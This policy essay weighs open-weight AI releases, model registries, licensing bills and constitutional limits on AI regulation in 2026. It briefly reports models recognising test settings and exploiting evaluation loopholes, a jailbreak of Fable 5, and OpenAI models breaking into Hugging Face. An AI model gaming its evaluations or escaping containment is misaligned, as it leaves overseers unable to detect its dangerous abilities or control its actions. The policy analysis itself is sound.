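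Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the gain. An attacker who can retry after each failure would probably lose less capability than the scores suggest.

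Much of the hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model worse at its main use. Someone who understands how a program manages memory can often work out how to break it. Removing material from the training data may work better in biology, where an attacker may need particular facts about a pathogen. Even there, fine-tuning can restore part of the missing ability, as with Evo 2.

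The removal also affects defenders. A hospital's security team that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro to test its own network gets the same weakened model, and the team can't sign in to get looser limits as Anthropic's vetted customers can.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of open weights care partly about independence. An order like the one on Fable 5 can't cut off a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. This helps explain why Chinese models appeal to foreign businesses and why a Chinese licensing system worries them.

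Open weights also help research. One group cited in comments to NTIA used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to cut the computing needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Small companies can build on a free model without paying to train one. NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and skilled people to countries with looser rules.

Those who favor restriction stress that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Anthropic could respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak on its own servers, but Moonshot can't do the same for copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on other people's computers. NTIA also noted that restricting models trained on biological data might make it harder to design or obtain biological weapons, and that rival countries could build on published US models.

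Safety testing can't fully establish whether a model's weights are safe to release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to recognize test settings and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A developer that hosts its model can fix the problem when it sees misuse, but after an open release it can't fix the copies others have downloaded.

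The strongest reply from advocates of open models is that releasing another one may add little risk if similar models are already available. This argument is good for models like Ergo, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on some tests, but much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous capability, because no equivalent is available yet. A sensible rule would therefore compare each new model with those people can already download, as the 2025 US rule did for closed models.

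A few months of hosted access before the weights are released would also give defenders a head start. Moonshot waited 12 days, which is probably too little time to fix much. But a longer wait would help only if other developers of equally strong models waited too, and no country can require that of all of them.

### Counting guns and copying files

A gun registry can work because guns are hard to copy, so an officer who finds a silencer can use its serial number to check whether it is registered to the person holding it. Even so, conversion devices, which are cheap to make, spread outside the registry. Model weights are even easier to reproduce. Under a possession rule, officials could punish people caught with unauthorized weights, but they couldn't find out how many copies exist or get them back, so the last dependable point of control is before the first copy leaves the developer.

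## Proposals for a model registry and licensing law

A government needs legal power to act before a model's weights leave the developer. Congress has never passed a law on who may release or use a powerful AI model, so in 2026 officials relied on export rules and informal pressure. Proposals for such a law start with a list of models that developers must report and go as far as letting the government stop a model's training.

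### A register of the most capable models

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed that each national government keep a central database of frontier models, the most capable ones. A developer would file an entry before releasing a model to the public. The threshold would be set above the models already on the market in 2024, so developers would not have to report those. Developers would check their entries twice a year.

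Each entry would include:

- the developer's identity, and whether the weights are open
- the number of parameters and the computing used in training
- the amount, type and source of the training data
- the security protecting the model
- the results of the developer's own tests, and how it monitors the model after release

The database would show officials what the leading models can do and whom to hold responsible for them. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which requires companies to name an agent to accept legal papers so that anyone suing them knows where to deliver the papers. They also want lawmakers to use the entries when writing later rules. The database would not list who uses a model or who holds copies of its weights.

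The proposal excluded licenses and mandatory safety standards. A developer that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered. The duty on businesses would probably matter more than the fine, because an unregistered model would lose its paying customers. That duty would also affect foreign developers, whom a US agency might struggle to fine.

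### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive wants much more than a list. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes most of the details:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
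- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- **A speed limit.** A much stronger model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with 14.
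- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities rise across the industry.

Under this plan the government would license the testers and could veto models. If an agency is slow to act, a developer that needs a license has to wait, while a developer facing only a veto can go ahead unless the law also makes it wait for test results.

Anthropic made two earlier proposals in 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about half of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. In October the company showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes from Politico's account.

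| | June framework | October draft bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials could block a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| What they could block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, and internal training and use |
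| State laws | Congress could override a few, after passing strict federal rules | Congress would override some | States could go further in most areas |

The October test is strict. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, the June order would have failed it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a strict test after the June shutdown, but in November Amodei moved toward a looser one that also covers training. He also opposes using compliance with an AI law as a defense in lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, despite considering Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

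### Bills for the next Congress

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of AI bills in the dozens. Four proposals bear on the release or shutdown of models:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could create the first comprehensive federal oversight of frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
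- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports.
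- Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19, in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). With so little of the session left, it is probably meant for the new Congress.

Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the veto as a reason to keep the rules light. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale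 expects more of both.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favors restricting dangerous models and draws on three existing regulatory systems. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then the factory that will build it. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory work, human trials, review, and monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it.

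Aircraft approval is a reasonable fit for AI because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so one approval could cover them all. But systems like this mostly regulate the product. The US program for dangerous germs also controls who may hold them and approves each shipment, which makes it the most similar to the gun registry.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

Congress built the federal controls on dangerous germs in stages. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to a white-supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on shipments. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession in 2002.

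A laboratory must now register before it keeps any of about 60 listed germs and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program. The laboratory names a responsible official, lists the germs it will handle and the people who will have access, and describes its security. Inspectors check these statements on site. Registration lasts up to three years. In recent years roughly 230 organizations have held it, slightly more than the 200 in Project Glasswing.

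Everyone with access also needs clearance from the FBI, which checks for disqualifying facts much like those that bar people from buying guns. The clearance expires after three years, while ATF's approval of a silencer owner does not expire. For the most dangerous germs, the laboratory must also assess each worker's suitability and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble.

Each shipment then goes through its own approval:

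1. The receiving and sending laboratories fill in a joint application.
2. Officials check that the recipient's registration covers that particular germ, then approve or refuse the shipment.
3. The laboratories have 30 days to complete an approved shipment.
4. The recipient reports its arrival within two business days, or raises the alarm if the package is more than 48 hours late.

The program's failures mostly happened where these checks didn't apply. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked lawfully with anthrax for years, sent the 2001 letters, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A check for past convictions would probably have cleared him.

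In 2015 a Maryland company found that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground was alive. Dugway had sent such samples to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. Officials never reviewed the shipments, because dead samples don't need approval. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model's weights, believing that training had removed a dangerous ability.

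Other failures involved records and oversight. In 2014, workers clearing a government storage room in Maryland found unregistered vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Texas A&M University paid a $1 million penalty after it failed to report that a worker had caught a listed disease. The CDC also has its own laboratories in the program, and Congress's auditors warned in 2017 that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees.

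### Which power would support an AI law

Congress's power over interstate commerce is the natural basis for a registry and licensing law. An AI company in California that sells answers to customers in Ohio is plainly engaged in interstate commerce, and so is one that buys chips and electricity to train a model.

Free model weights are harder to regulate under the commerce power, because the person who posts them may sell nothing. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there isn't an economic activity. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affects a national market. A free model that competes with paid ones looks more like the cannabis in *Raich*. The drafters should still name the commerce power in the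 text, because the Texas judge who ruled on the gun rules refused to uphold them under a power that Congress hadn't used.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to controls on publication. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export an encryption program he had written. A federal court treated the source code as speech. The appeals court agreed but did not extend this to object code, because it doesn't communicate with people. The appeals court's decision never became binding.

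Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The weights resemble object code because they are billions of numbers that no person can read. But people use models to write and learn, and Mark and Scher accept that the text people produce with them is probably protected. A court could decide that blocking a model also blocks that speech.

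Even if model weights are speech, Mark and Scher think the government could require approval before release if the law has enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Courts also reject permits for speech that let officials decide as they like, so a law with unpublished criteria would be especially vulnerable to a legal challenge. Classifying AI research papers as secret would be even harder to justify in court, because the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

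### What a refused applicant is owed

The Constitution requires fair process when the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to. If a law requires an agency to approve every model that passes listed tests, a developer whose model passes has such an entitlement. If the agency may refuse for any reason it finds persuasive, the developer has little basis for claiming one. A vague law can therefore leave applicants with fewer procedural rights than a strict one.

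Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible but advise lawmakers to define the entitlement and when it begins. But before an agency withdraws an existing license, federal administrative law generally requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent risks to the public. Amodei wants any power to block models to follow a defined process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

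### What existing statutes allow

Without a new law, officials have narrower powers. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, concerns exports and foreign nationals. Emergency economic powers let a president block foreign transactions, but Congress exempted informational materials from them, and those might include published weights. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies, to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations. That was the closest the United States has come to a federal model registry, and it ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

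Courts have also become less willing to find new powers in old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle an issue of great economic or political importance. In 2024, judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher conclude that general approval of AI models would need new legislation.

### Objections and replies

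Critics argue that a registry can turn into a licensing system, and they cite China as an example. Under a 2022 rule, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. For chatbots, the regulator turned this filing into a test before launch, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public in August 2023 only after approval.

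US lawmakers could keep a model registry from turning into a licensing system by making each filing take effect when the agency receives it and giving the agency no power to reject it. The proposal from McKernon and colleagues needs such a clause, because an agency that delayed an entry would keep businesses from using the model. A later Congress could repeal the clause. The Select Agent Program expanded from regulating shipments to regulating possession and then to judging individual workers, though lawmakers and agencies took each step openly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's informal approvals in 2026 as "de facto" licensing. Those approvals needed no registry, so refusing to create one is weak protection against licensing.

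Amodei conceded in a June 2026 essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require a federal test before release but let developers go ahead if the testers miss a deadline. It argues that such a rule is only as strong as the testing agency's staff and tools.

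The volume of work, at least, would be modest. With five developers each submitting four models a year, and 30 days per test:

models under test at once = 20 ÷ 365 × 30 ≈ 1.6

The numbers are illustrative, and releases tend to bunch together, but a few strong teams could handle the work. Finding skilled evaluators is harder. Anthropic's October draft would have used private evaluators, whom the developers could pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

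**Rules protect the biggest companies.** A large developer can afford assessments and embedded evaluators, and may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The usual answer is to exempt developers below a certain size. Anthropic's June framework would have exempted any developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. That protects start-ups, but a company approaching either figure would face a sudden jump in costs, and Anthropic itself sells the leading product. It proposed that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from companies and from outside the industry. Exempting small developers also exempts inexpensive models with dangerous specialties, such as some of the biology tools.

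### What each proposal rests on

| Measure | Legal footing | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| A US version of the model registry | A new statute, most naturally under the commerce power | Repeal, or a ruling that it compels speech |
| Amodei's outline and the bills to block models | A new statute, most naturally under the commerce power | Repeal, or a free-speech ruling on weights |
| Export orders like the one on Fable 5 | The Export Control Reform Act | Withdrawal by the department, or a ruling that remote use isn't an export |
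| The White House framework | An executive order and the companies' consent | Revocation by a president, or a company's refusal |
| Company access tiers | The company's contracts with customers | A change in the company's terms |

The gun registry's rules for silencers rested on the taxing power and fell once the tax was zero. A law based on the commerce power would be more secure, because AI companies will keep selling across state lines whatever Congress does to tax rates. Today's controls on AI access are less secure than the gun registry was, since a president, a cabinet secretary or a company can end most of them without a vote in Congress.
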